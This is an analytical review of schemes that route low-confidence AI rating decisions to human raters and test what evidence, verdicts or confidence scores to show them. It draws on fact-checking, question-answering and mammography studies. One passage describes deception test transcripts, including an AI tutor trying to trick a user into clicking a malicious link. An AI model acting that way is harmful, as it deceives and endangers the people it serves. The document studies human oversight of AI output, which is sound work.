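One way to catch confident mistakes is to have a second AI rater judge the same items and send people the ones the two disagree on. How well this works depends on how many mistakes the two models share. Suppose each misjudges 1,200 of 10,000 sentences. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 2,110 sentences, which include about 1,060 of the first model's mistakes. If they share half their mistakes, they disagree on 1,200 sentences, which include only 600 of the first model's mistakes. Models that have similar training data or read the same web pages are likely to share many mistakes. The designer can count the shared mistakes on a few hundred labelled items before paying for the second model.

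Another option is to train a model to predict where a person would disagree with the AI. Choosing items this way did poorly in the peer-review study by Tan and colleagues, and results from Xu and colleagues suggest another reason for caution. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of Xu and colleagues' test items, while the overall accuracies imply that the AI was right and people wrong on about 28%. When only one was right, it was the AI about three times in four, so sending likely disagreements to people and accepting their answers would have made the results worse. It is more useful to predict only the cases where the person would be right and the AI wrong.

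The kind of item may help with that. FACTS Search is a set of questions that people can answer by searching the web. All 12 questions that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only one fact, such as the oldest film an actress had produced. The AI did better than people on questions that chained several facts together. In Hidden Agenda, one of the sets of deception transcripts, people caught attempts to manipulate a user socially, while the AI caught technical threats such as disguised links. Xu and colleagues suggest routing items by these differences, but they found the patterns by reading the disagreements afterwards and did not test them as rules on new items.

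A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is right from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while working on the answer. Building one requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Probes could help if the activations contain signs of error that the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect. Xu and colleagues propose probes for cases where a model is confidently wrong, but only as future work. A probe's output is another confidence score, so it would need the same checks for calibration and discrimination.

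### DeepMind's first experiment

Jain and colleagues first had 475 people rate their 1,918 sentences without AI help. Each sentence got 5.5 ratings on average, and the researchers used the most common one, counting ties as "inaccurate". Individual ratings matched the trusted label 75.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the human majority and 87.7% for the AI rater.

The researchers then let the human majority decide the sentences on which the AI's confidence fell below the 0.62 threshold, and the AI decided the rest. This hybrid was right on 89.3% of the sentences, a statistically significant improvement on the AI alone (p = 0.012). On the 280 sentences left to people, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

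These figures are consistent with each other. The gain from routing is the share of items that people decide, multiplied by how much better they do on those items:

280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 0.146 × 10.8 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

Having people decide the 14.6% of sentences chosen by the AI's confidence raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, a gain of about 30 sentences. If people had decided a random 14.6% instead, accuracy would have fallen to about 86.7%, because they were less accurate than the AI overall.

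The confidence score was decent at finding mistakes. The 280 sentences were under 15% of the set but contained nearly half of the AI's errors. In the batch of 10,000, people would see about 1,460 sentences, which would include about 580 of the AI's 1,230 mistakes, roughly three times as many as a random draw. But people would also misjudge about 420 of the 1,460, so the total number of mistakes would fall by only about 160, to 1,070. Of those, 650 would be in sentences above the threshold, which people don't check.

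At 25 ratings an hour, majority votes on these sentences would take about two hours for each mistake removed. Single ratings would take less time per mistake. In a later wave of the study, individual raters without help were right on 67.3% of the same 280 sentences. At that accuracy, one rating per sentence would remove about 100 mistakes in about 60 hours. The raters in that wave worked at a little over half the speed, so the actual time saving would be smaller.

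The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result. They picked 0.62 because hybrid accuracy peaked around there, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high, and they list the lack of a separate set of sentences as a key limitation. The improvement doesn't depend on that exact threshold, since the hybrid beat the AI over a range of thresholds up to about 0.74. When more practiced raters from the same pool later judged the sentences again, the hybrid reached 90.3% with the threshold still at 0.62. This second round is a fair test of the human half of the scheme, but it reused the same sentences and AI verdicts.

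The size of the gain is also uncertain. With 280 sentences, and if human and AI errors are independent, the 95% interval around the 10.8-point difference is about 3 to 19 points. Across the whole set, that is a gain of 0.4 to 2.7 points. The chatbot replies date from late 2023 and early 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for newer systems.

### Four more right answers out of 952

Xu and colleagues tested the idea again on a much wider range of tasks, directed by Rishub Jain, a lead author on the DeepMind study. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including reading comprehension on long stories, graduate-level science questions, web-search questions and the deception transcripts. They dropped one source from the routing tests because the AI was right on 98.3% of its items. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 items to fit the corrections and choose thresholds, and kept the other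 952 for the test.

GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test items, and the majority of up to three human answers was right on 49.9%. The best hybrid reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or four items, better than GPT-5-mini alone. Three of those four items were FACTS Search questions and one was a science question. On the other six sources, routing made no difference overall.

Even that small figure overstates how much routing can help when rater time is scarce. The two rules that reached 69.3% used the AI's confidence and people's confidence in their own answers, which isn't known until they have done the work. The rule that used only the AI's confidence reached 69.2%, which is three extra items.

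A perfect router would have done far better, reaching 77.8% accuracy by sending people exactly the 8.9% of items (about 85) that they got right and the AI got wrong. The thresholds left 93% to 99% of items with the AI.

The gain is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Xu and colleagues put the power of their test at 5.4%, meaning that if the true gain were 0.4 points, a study like theirs would detect it about one time in twenty. That is about as often as a test at the usual 5% significance level gives a false positive when there is no effect. They had planned for at least 1,500 items, enough to detect an effect as large as DeepMind's, but the calibration split left only 952 for the test, and the effect turned out much smaller.

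### Why people helped more in one study than in the other

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the test | 1,918 | 952 |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Human majority | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| Best hybrid | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| AI on low-confidence items | 60.5% of 280 | 37.7% of 122 |
| Human majority on the same items | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Items used to choose the threshold | the test items | separate items |

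The last two accuracy rows explain most of the difference. In both studies, the AI did much worse on its low-confidence items than on the rest, so its confidence partly predicted its accuracy. In DeepMind's study, people did clearly better than the AI on those items. In the other study, where the 122 low-confidence items were the lowest tenth or fifth from each source, people did slightly worse than the AI. The questions that were hard for GPT-5-mini were also hard for people, who were unlikely to solve a specialist chemistry problem or a long logic puzzle.

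The answer format contributes to this. The DeepMind researchers reduced the raters' verdicts to "accurate" or "inaccurate" before scoring them, so when the AI was wrong, a rater who disagreed with it was right. On a free-text question, a person who disagrees with the AI can also be wrong. People in the study by Xu and colleagues could also use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, which may have led some to make the same mistakes as GPT-5-mini.

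The studies agree more closely on facts that people can look up. On FACTS Search, the AI alone scored 86.7% and the hybrid 88.3%, a gain of about 1.6 points, as in DeepMind's study. On the 20 FACTS Search questions in the low-confidence set, people were right on nine and the AI on six. A difference of three questions is very weak evidence, but it is in the same direction as the result from DeepMind's 280 sentences. Routing by confidence seems to work where ordinary people with a search engine can solve the items on which the AI has low confidence. It would be a mistake to expect the same for expert questions or deception without testing. The study used only lay raters, so experts might give a different result on the expert questions.

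### Which mammograms get a second reader

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues tested a related scheme in Swedish breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In their MASAI trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI.

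The score measures the risk of cancer, not confidence, but here ranking examinations from highest to lowest risk gives nearly the same order as ranking them from least to most confident. Earlier studies of the same software found that close to 90% of the cancers caught at screening had a score of 10. With about six cancers per thousand women, that means only around 6% of the women with a score of 10 have cancer. The AI is therefore least sure about the examinations with the highest risk, where a mistake would also do the most harm, and nearly certain that the others are clear.

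*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported on the full trial of almost 106,000 women. Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group (61,248 compared with 109,692). They still found more cancers with the AI (6.4 per thousand women compared with 5.0), with no significant rise in false alarms.

The final results cover interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a normal result and so include those that the readers missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial set out to show that the AI-supported method produces at most 20% more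 interval cancers, and it succeeded, because the upper end of the confidence interval is below 1.20. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as fewer missed cancers, but the difference, 82 interval cancers compared with 93, could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity was significant, but it came more from the 76 additional cancers found at screening than from the 11 fewer that surfaced later. Some of the 76 might otherwise have appeared only after the two-year follow-up, and others might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

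For anyone designing a rating scheme, the trial is good evidence that an AI score can be used to choose which cases get a second opinion. It is weaker evidence for relying on the AI's judgment alone, because a radiologist read every examination. The trial also can't isolate the effect of routing, because radiologists in the AI group saw the risk score and, for scores of 8 to 10, marks on suspicious areas. They were also instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Removing second readers is unlikely to have increased cancer detection by itself, so the marks, scores and instructions probably explain much of the increase. All the reading took place at one site, and nearly all the radiologists had years of experience.

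### Setting a threshold and checking it again

The two routing studies and the trial suggest the following procedure.

1. Draw items from the stream that the scheme will handle and get trusted answers for them. Oversample the low-confidence end and weight the results accordingly. Only about 15% of DeepMind's sentences were at or below 0.62, so a random draw of 500 would yield about 73.
2. Have the raters who will do the job judge these items, with the same number of ratings per item and the same help on screen, since evidence beside an item can change how well they do.
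3. Split the items. Use one part to correct the confidence scores and choose the threshold, and keep the other for a final test.
4. Measure AUROC separately for each kind of item. Where it is close to 0.5, a threshold will do no better than a random draw, and the designer needs another signal.
5. Sort the items into bands of confidence and compare human and AI accuracy in each. Start with the lowest band and move the threshold up for as long as the gain is worth the rater time.
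6. Fix the threshold, then measure the AI alone, people alone and the hybrid on the untouched items.

The fifth step might give the following invented figures for a batch of 10,000 sentences, with one rating each:

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI right | Raters right | Extra right verdicts if raters decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.55 | 700 | 55% | 70% | +105 |
| 0.56–0.62 | 800 | 65% | 72% | +56 |
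| 0.63–0.70 | 1,000 | 73% | 74% | +10 |
| 0.71–0.80 | 1,500 | 82% | 76% | −90 |

A threshold of 0.70 is the most accurate, adding 171 right verdicts with 2,500 ratings. A threshold of 0.62 adds 161 with 1,500 ratings. The lower threshold is the clear choice if raters have time for only 1,500 ratings. It is also the better choice if they have more time, because ten more right verdicts don't justify another 1,000 ratings. Raising the threshold to 0.80 would lose more than half of the gain.

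Real estimates are noisier than the table suggests. If the third band has 200 labelled sentences, the one-point difference between raters and the AI has a 95% margin of error of nearly nine points either way. Where exactly the accuracy curve peaks is then mostly luck. It is safer to find a range of thresholds with similar results and choose one near the lower end, where people have less to read.

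A threshold can go out of date when the AI changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography system on past examinations. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. The same threshold therefore catches a different set of cases after an update, and the designer should repeat the whole procedure before relying on it. Repeating it also makes sense when the stream of items changes, or after developers train the AI on ratings in a way that could distort its confidence.

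If the confidence threshold is a fixed number, such as 0.62, a new model that reports higher confidence across the board will send people fewer items, even if it makes just as many mistakes. Sending a fixed share, such as the least confident 15%, keeps the workload steady, but the confidence at the cut-off can drift without anyone noticing. Logging both the share and the cut-off makes either change visible.

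Raters' accuracy can change too. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the accuracy of individual raters working without help rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the third. Raters who have improved that much may be more accurate than the AI in confidence bands where they used to be less accurate, so the best threshold may move up. To find out, the designer needs human ratings of items above the current threshold. The DeepMind researchers collected such ratings in their second wave, when they had people rate all 611 sentences with a confidence of 0.75 or less, although only 280 were at or below 0.62.

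## Choosing where evidence and counter-evidence appear, and in what form

Once a sentence goes to a human rater, the designer must also decide what to show beside it. The designer could base this on the value of information, but estimating that takes ratings that a new scheme doesn't have. A simpler start is a fixed rule, such as showing evidence only when the AI's confidence is low, only when a mistake would have serious consequences, or only when the rater and the AI are likely to disagree. Another rule is to add counter-evidence only when the rater already leans towards the AI's view.

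### Evidence on low-confidence items

Jain and colleagues in effect use the low-confidence rule, because people in their scheme rate only low-confidence sentences. The rule helps only if the AI's research is useful even when its verdict is doubtful. That was far from certain for their 280 low-confidence sentences, on which the AI was less accurate than unaided people.

Their second wave of experiments compared ten conditions, each with its own group of about 72 raters. One group had no assistance. One saw the AI's search results, and another saw those results plus the quotations the AI had selected from them (evidence-only assistance). Six groups saw different combinations of evidence with reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a one-turn debate, the pair of opposing write-ups mentioned earlier.

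The table gives the accuracy of individual raters in five of the conditions. The researchers don't state the 45% figure, but the other numbers in its row imply it.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
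| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

Showing evidence alone was the only form of assistance that significantly beat no assistance (p = .023). It helped on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did no harm on the others. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but caused serious over-reliance when it was wrong (p < .001). A verdict shown with a confidence score also lowered accuracy on the AI's mistakes (p = .042). Verdicts alone and reasoning without verdicts did not lower it significantly, but at least one came close (p just above .054), so these results do not establish that either is safe.

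This was a fairly weak form of debate. The model had not been trained to argue for an assigned side, so the researchers used the best write-up from the runs that happened to reach each verdict. For the algae sentence, the case against it would have been the best write-up from the 13 runs that called it inaccurate.

Evidence-only assistance isn't neutral either. The AI selected the quotations in a run that had reached its majority verdict. A program checked that they were verbatim, but not that they were representative. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may often be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. But they sorted the results by whether the final verdict was right, not by the quality of the quotations, so the experiment can't show what happens when the quotations mislead.

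Every form of assistance also slowed raters down, and evidence slowed them more than most other forms did. On these sentences, an unaided rater is 6.8 points more accurate than the AI and a rater with evidence is 12.8 points more accurate than the AI, so the gain per rating is almost 1.9 times as large with evidence. If other equally useful sentences are waiting to be rated, evidence is worth using as long as it lengthens each rating by less than about 90%.

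### How firm the six-point gain is

Jain and colleagues give the unaided accuracy as 69.3% in a figure caption and as 67.3% in their appendix. The second number is almost certainly right, because it agrees with the separate results for sentences the AI got right (60.5% of the slice) and wrong:

0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 ≈ 67.4

The gain from evidence is then 6.0 points, not 4.0.

A larger problem is that this was the best of nine comparisons with the unaided group, and the researchers don't mention correcting for that. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies the p-value by nine, raising it from .023 to about .21. The over-reliance caused by reasoning and verdicts would still be clearly significant after the same correction. The experiment is therefore better evidence that verdicts can do harm than that quotations help.

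A partial repeat found a weaker effect in the same direction. The researchers offered new groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. With the bonus, raters who saw evidence were right 72.4% of the time and unaided raters 68.9%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .348). The unaided group had also done its work a week earlier. The six-point gain was the best of nine results, so it is likely to be somewhat inflated, and a gain of three to five points seems more realistic.

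The bonus did not eliminate over-reliance. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong.

### The 91.3% hybrid

The second wave produced too few ratings per sentence for useful majority votes, so Jain and colleagues ran the evidence-only condition again with 264 people. On the low-confidence sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority 84.5%. When these majorities decided the low-confidence sentences and the AI decided the rest, the hybrid was right on 91.3% of the full set, compared with 89.3% for the hybrid with unaided raters (p = .001). In the batch of 10,000, that would leave about 870 mistakes instead of 1,070.

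However, the unaided ratings came from the first wave, and the follow-up was open to everyone who had taken part before. Some of the two-point gain may therefore come from practice, as the researchers acknowledge. They capped the number of ratings per sentence at the same level for both sets of ratings, so the gain doesn't come from extra votes.

The third wave offers a fairer comparison because assisted and unaided raters came from the same experienced pool and worked over the same period. The hybrid reached 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without, a difference of about four sentences out of 1,918. Each sentence had fewer ratings, about 3.6, which makes the majority votes less reliable. Even so, the 91.3% is best read as the result of both evidence and practice, and evidence may account for only a small part of the improvement from 89.3%.

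### Explanations when the AI is probably right

Another possible rule is to give raters assistance on every item but vary its form with the AI's confidence. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, propose showing the AI's explanation when it is likely to be right and the raw passages when it is likely to be wrong. They did not test this rule, but their experimental results can be used to estimate how well it would work.

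Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims from a set of 200, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to be hard to check. The workers were split into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claim, and the others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation that included its verdict, explanations for both sides, or the passages together with the single explanation. ChatGPT was then running GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date, and its verdicts were right on 78% of the claims.

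| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People were almost as accurate overall with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), and explanations cut the time per claim from 2.5 minutes to 1.0. However, accepting ChatGPT's verdict without any human check would have been more accurate (78%) and taken no rater time.

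People shown both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim and did not do significantly better than with the passages alone. Many used the passages to correct a wrong explanation, but average accuracy on claims with wrong explanations was still 11 points lower than with the passages alone. The groups were small, so this difference is uncertain.

Let p be the probability that the AI is right on an item. If people do as well as in the table, their expected accuracy is

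- with an explanation: 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)
- with passages: 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

People are equally accurate with passages and explanations when p is about 0.70, so the proposed rule would show passages below that point and explanations above it. But once p passes about 0.73, the AI alone is more accurate than a person reading its explanation, so explanations are the best choice only when p is between about 0.70 and 0.73.

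The same calculation with DeepMind's figures gives a similar result. Evidence-only assistance is better than reasoning and verdicts until p reaches about 0.74, and above about 0.76 the AI does better alone. Both calculations assume that raters respond to right and wrong assistance in the same way at every confidence level. This is unlikely to be exactly true, but it would have to be badly wrong for explanations to be the best option over a wide range of p.

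Jain and colleagues tried varying assistance by confidence. In the third wave, each condition covered the entire set of sentences. Raters had no assistance, evidence only, or reasoning and verdicts with or without a confidence score. The researchers could then combine the ratings, for example by using evidence-only ratings at low confidence, ratings made with the full output at medium confidence, and the AI's own verdict at high confidence. They report that this did not raise accuracy above a hybrid with one form of assistance, though they give no figure for the combination. They attribute this to the AI still being more accurate than assisted raters at higher confidence, which fits the narrow range above. The raters were also experienced by then and gained little from any form of assistance, so mixing forms had little room to improve accuracy.

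### Suggested answers

Quotations are less useful for a logic puzzle or a question about a long story, because there may be no web page that contains the answer. For their wider range of tasks, Xu and colleagues tried top-2 assistance, in which GPT-5-mini gave its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. They collected ratings with this assistance only on low-confidence items, 122 of which were in the test set.

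Top-2 assistance raised the accuracy of individual answers from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI alone (37.7%). The gain was significant when the AI was right (43.5% to 60.9%, p = .006) but not when it was wrong (19.3% to 24.6%, p = .213).

The researchers call this over-reliance, but the evidence is mixed. Unlike the DeepMind raters who saw verdicts, these people did not become less accurate on the items the AI got wrong. The assistance helped about 12 points more when the AI was right, but the 95% interval is roughly −2 to 26, so even this difference is uncertain. However, when the AI's main answer was wrong, people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time. Only 22.0% of those adopted answers were correct, in cases where the second suggestion was right. People who rejected the suggestions were right 28.9% of the time, but they may have known more about the question.

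The gain also nearly disappears under majority voting, where the score rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%, or four more items. A hybrid whose raters had top-2 assistance did no better than one whose raters were unaided. Suggestions may mainly help the weaker raters in a group, whom the majority would have outvoted anyway.

After reading through the items, Xu and colleagues concluded that suggestions help when they are easier to check than to come up with. On long stories, a suggested answer helped people know what to look for, and individual accuracy rose from 35.4% to 54.2%. On tedious tasks, people tended to use a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. The order of suggestions also matters, because people tended to favor the first even when the second was correct. On web-search questions, the closest to fact-checking, the majority got six of 20 right with suggestions, down from nine, but individual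 accuracy rose from 31.7% to 36.7%.

The same study applied the low-confidence rule within each item. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones and answered them all. People helped with those where its confidence was below 0.8, and the model then combined the answers. On the low-confidence web-search questions, this method got 11 of 20 right, two more than the unaided majority. On the 17 low-confidence deception transcripts, it got none right, while unaided people got nine.

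One of those transcripts showed an AI tutor trying to make a user click a malicious link in a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the transcript into ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. If the AI leaves out an important question, directing people to the parts it is unsure about can't help.

### Counter-evidence for everyone

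A rater who knows that the AI is usually right may be prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. A standard remedy is to make people consider the opposite view, and the simplest way to do this is to show every rater the case for both answers.

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, showing people explanations for both sides instead of a single explanation raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where it was right. Both changes were significant. By the same calculation as before, two-sided explanations beat a single one only when the AI is less than 60% likely to be right. Compared with plain passages, two-sided explanations led to accuracy only two points higher where ChatGPT was wrong and six points lower where it was right.

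Part of the problem is that ChatGPT could write a convincing case for a false claim. One such claim was that Joe Torre, a former New York Yankees manager, ranked third in baseball history for wins. He ranked fifth, but ChatGPT's supporting explanation repeated the error. Sometimes ChatGPT's failure to argue a side was more useful. In about a quarter of the reasons they gave for their judgments, people said that both explanations supported the same answer.

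*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested two-sided arguments with people who knew that the AI was usually but not always right. The 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI had answered three of the four correctly. Participants gave a first answer with a probability, discussed the question with a chatbot and then answered again. Half also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the discussion.

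Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments, 69% without them, and 75% for the AI alone. The arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but they reduced deference. Between participants' first and final answers, the odds they gave to the AI's answer rose about threefold on average with the arguments and about fivefold without them.

Participants who had read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions the AI had got wrong (p < .001). This is encouraging, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, and each participant saw only one such question. The study also found no sign that the arguments helped people tell when the AI was wrong. They seem to have made people generally more sceptical, which improves accuracy when the AI is wrong but reduces it when the AI is right. The final probabilities were slightly worse in the group that saw the arguments by one measure,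 the Brier score.

A second study by Recchia and colleagues suggests that finding evidence oneself does not always prevent the bias. Participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then checked them online, some with research guidance from the same model. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. These participants had read the AI's answer before they began searching, whereas DeepMind's evidence-only raters did not see a verdict. This is a plausible reason to withhold the verdict, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that withholding it helps.

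### Using the rater's first answer

The remaining two rules for choosing when to intervene depend on whether the rater and the AI agree. A designer can find this out by asking the rater for a first verdict before showing anything, as Recchia and colleagues did. Predicting agreement instead saves a step but adds another source of error.

DeepMind's figures for unaided raters show what each rule would reach. For every 1,000 individual ratings on the low-confidence slice, the expected split is:

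| | Rater right | Rater wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 431 | 174 |
| AI wrong | 243 | 152 |

Because there are only two verdicts, the rater and the AI agree when both are right or both are wrong. Showing evidence only where they disagree would reach 174 of the 326 human mistakes and miss the other 152, where the AI made the same mistake. About a quarter of all agreements here are wrong, yet this rule relies on agreement being a good sign.

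Evidence would also appear beside 243 verdicts where the rater was right and the AI wrong, which are the cases where human raters are most useful. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic study of people answering questions with a chatbot's help, and concluded that much of the benefit probably came from people having knowledge the model lacked. If a rater disagrees because of such knowledge, persuasive evidence from the model could lead them to abandon a right answer. DeepMind's evidence-only raters did no worse on the AI's mistakes, which is somewhat reassuring if the evidence consists of quotations without a verdict.

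Counter-evidence for raters who lean towards the AI's view instead targets the 152 verdicts where rater and AI were both wrong. This is a selective version of the two-sided arguments that Recchia and colleagues showed to everyone in one group. It may also cast doubt on the 431 verdicts where both were right. It does more good than harm only if the fraction of shared mistakes it corrects is more than about 2.8 times (431/152) the fraction of right verdicts it overturns.

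We can roughly estimate that ratio from the results of Si and colleagues. With a single explanation, 65% of people followed ChatGPT when it was wrong and 87% when it was right. Showing the opposing case as well cut those shares by 21 and 14 percentage points. If all the change came from people who would otherwise have agreed with ChatGPT, the opposing case corrected 32% of the mistakes they would have shared with it and overturned 16% of the shared right answers, a ratio of two. At those rates, showing the opposing case for the ratings in the table above would correct about 49 and spoil about 69.

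This estimate combines two quite different experiments, and better counter-evidence could reverse the result. When a claim is true, a verbatim quotation contradicting it may be harder to produce than an AI-written argument against it. The rule would also do better on items where the AI is wrong more often. But even on a subset of items where the AI is wrong 40% of the time, a rater's agreement with the AI is not enough reason to show counter-evidence.

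### Evidence where mistakes are costly

Si and colleagues come close to a rule of showing evidence on high-stakes items when they warn against replacing passages with explanations in high-stakes settings. The rule assumes that someone can identify those items before they are rated and that the evidence is likely to improve the verdict. High stakes don't guarantee that the second assumption holds. If the evidence misleads raters, showing it on the most important items does the most damage.

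The stakes affect how much time is worth spending on the most accurate form of assistance, but not which form that is. If a mistake does twenty times as much harm, the expected harm is twenty times as large with both passages and explanations. With the accuracies that Si and colleagues measured, and an AI that is 60% likely to be right, passages would give 69% accuracy and explanations 66%. Passages take about a minute and a half longer, which may be too long for a trivial sentence about algae but not for one about the dose of a medicine.

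There is a stronger case for showing counter-evidence when one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other. In the earlier invented example, where both kinds were equally harmful, counter-evidence was worth showing only if the sentence was less than 80% likely to be accurate. If passing a false sentence is twenty times as harmful as rejecting a true one, that limit rises to about 99%. Counter-evidence would then be worth showing even for a dose that a well-calibrated AI rater rates as 97% likely to be accurate.

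## Deciding whether raters see the AI's confidence

The 97% in the last example can determine what the rater sees even if the rater isn't shown that number. Routing works the same way, since the rater just gets a sentence to judge. Whether to show the confidence is a separate decision, and there is separate evidence about it.

A designer who wants to show it has several options. For the algae sentence, with its confidence of 0.61, the screen could contain:

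- a percentage ("61%") or a frequency ("right 6 times out of 10");
- a label, such as "low confidence";
- a verbal hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but this seems accurate";
- a mark on the part of the item that the AI is unsure about;
- a notice that the AI was unsure and referred the sentence to a human, without saying which way it leaned.

Raters learn little from confidence percentages or labels once a threshold has selected the items. In the running example, raters see only sentences with a confidence between 0.50 and 0.62, so every percentage would fall in that range and every label would be "low". A hedge also reveals the AI's verdict, and in DeepMind's experiments, showing raters a verdict with a confidence score made them less accurate on items the AI got wrong.

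### Following the number without doing better

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 crowdworkers predict whether people in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice rounds, they each made 40 predictions, giving their own answer first and then choosing between it and a model's. Half the workers saw a statement that the model was right "N times out of 10" on similar people. These numbers were well calibrated, and the researchers drew the cases equally from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%.

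Without confidence scores, workers switched to the model about equally often at every level of confidence, but with the scores they switched much more often when the model's confidence was above 80%. This was true even for workers who had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's answer. Showing the scores did not make workers' final predictions significantly more accurate.

The workers alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The model was more accurate in every confidence band, and the cases that were hard for it were also hard for the workers. With only two possible answers, the model was therefore right in most disagreements, even when its confidence was low. Keeping their own answer because the model showed low confidence made workers less accurate on average. High confidence was a good reason to follow the model, but in those cases workers mostly agreed with it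 already.

The study had only 36 people in each half, so it could have missed a modest gain. The researchers also tried to give people an advantage by training a second model without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and telling participants about the omission. This made no clear difference, but the second model was almost as accurate as the full one (83% compared with 84%), so the advantage was slight.

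### What people believe the model knows

People form an impression of the AI's confidence even when the screen doesn't show it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate that impression is. In the first experiment, 122 people read a language model's answers with its explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance, compared with about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence.

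In a second experiment, 179 people read statements such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one, or none. People's estimates were higher when the wording was more confident. Longer explanations also made people more confident, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Putting a long explanation under a low-confidence label may therefore undo some of the label's effect.

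The researchers then simulated an honest display by keeping only the estimates where the wording matched the model's confidence. These estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the answers that participants chose themselves on the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Someone who doesn't know any physics can only guess at a better answer to a question about colliding carts, even after learning that the model's answer is doubtful.

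A fact-checker with a search engine is in a better position, because a low confidence score gives them a reason to search. But the score only partly separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published AUROCs on realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard over half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

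Raters can also misread the number. If the AI has judged the algae sentence inaccurate with a confidence of 0.61, a rater who sees "61%" may think the sentence is probably accurate. The screen needs an explanation of what the percentage refers to, which is hard to write without revealing the verdict.

### Probabilities for puzzles and for arguments

The value of a displayed probability also depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other kinds of help. In one study, 100 people in five groups each attempted ten visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel of a pattern. The group without AI help got 24.6% right. The four groups that saw an AI's answer, which was right on six of the ten puzzles, scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that also saw a probability for every option did best, but the differences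 between these four groups were not significant.

Another study used logic questions from the US law school admission test, with 20 people per group. The AI again answered six in ten correctly.

| What people saw | Agreed when AI was right | Corrected AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
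| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
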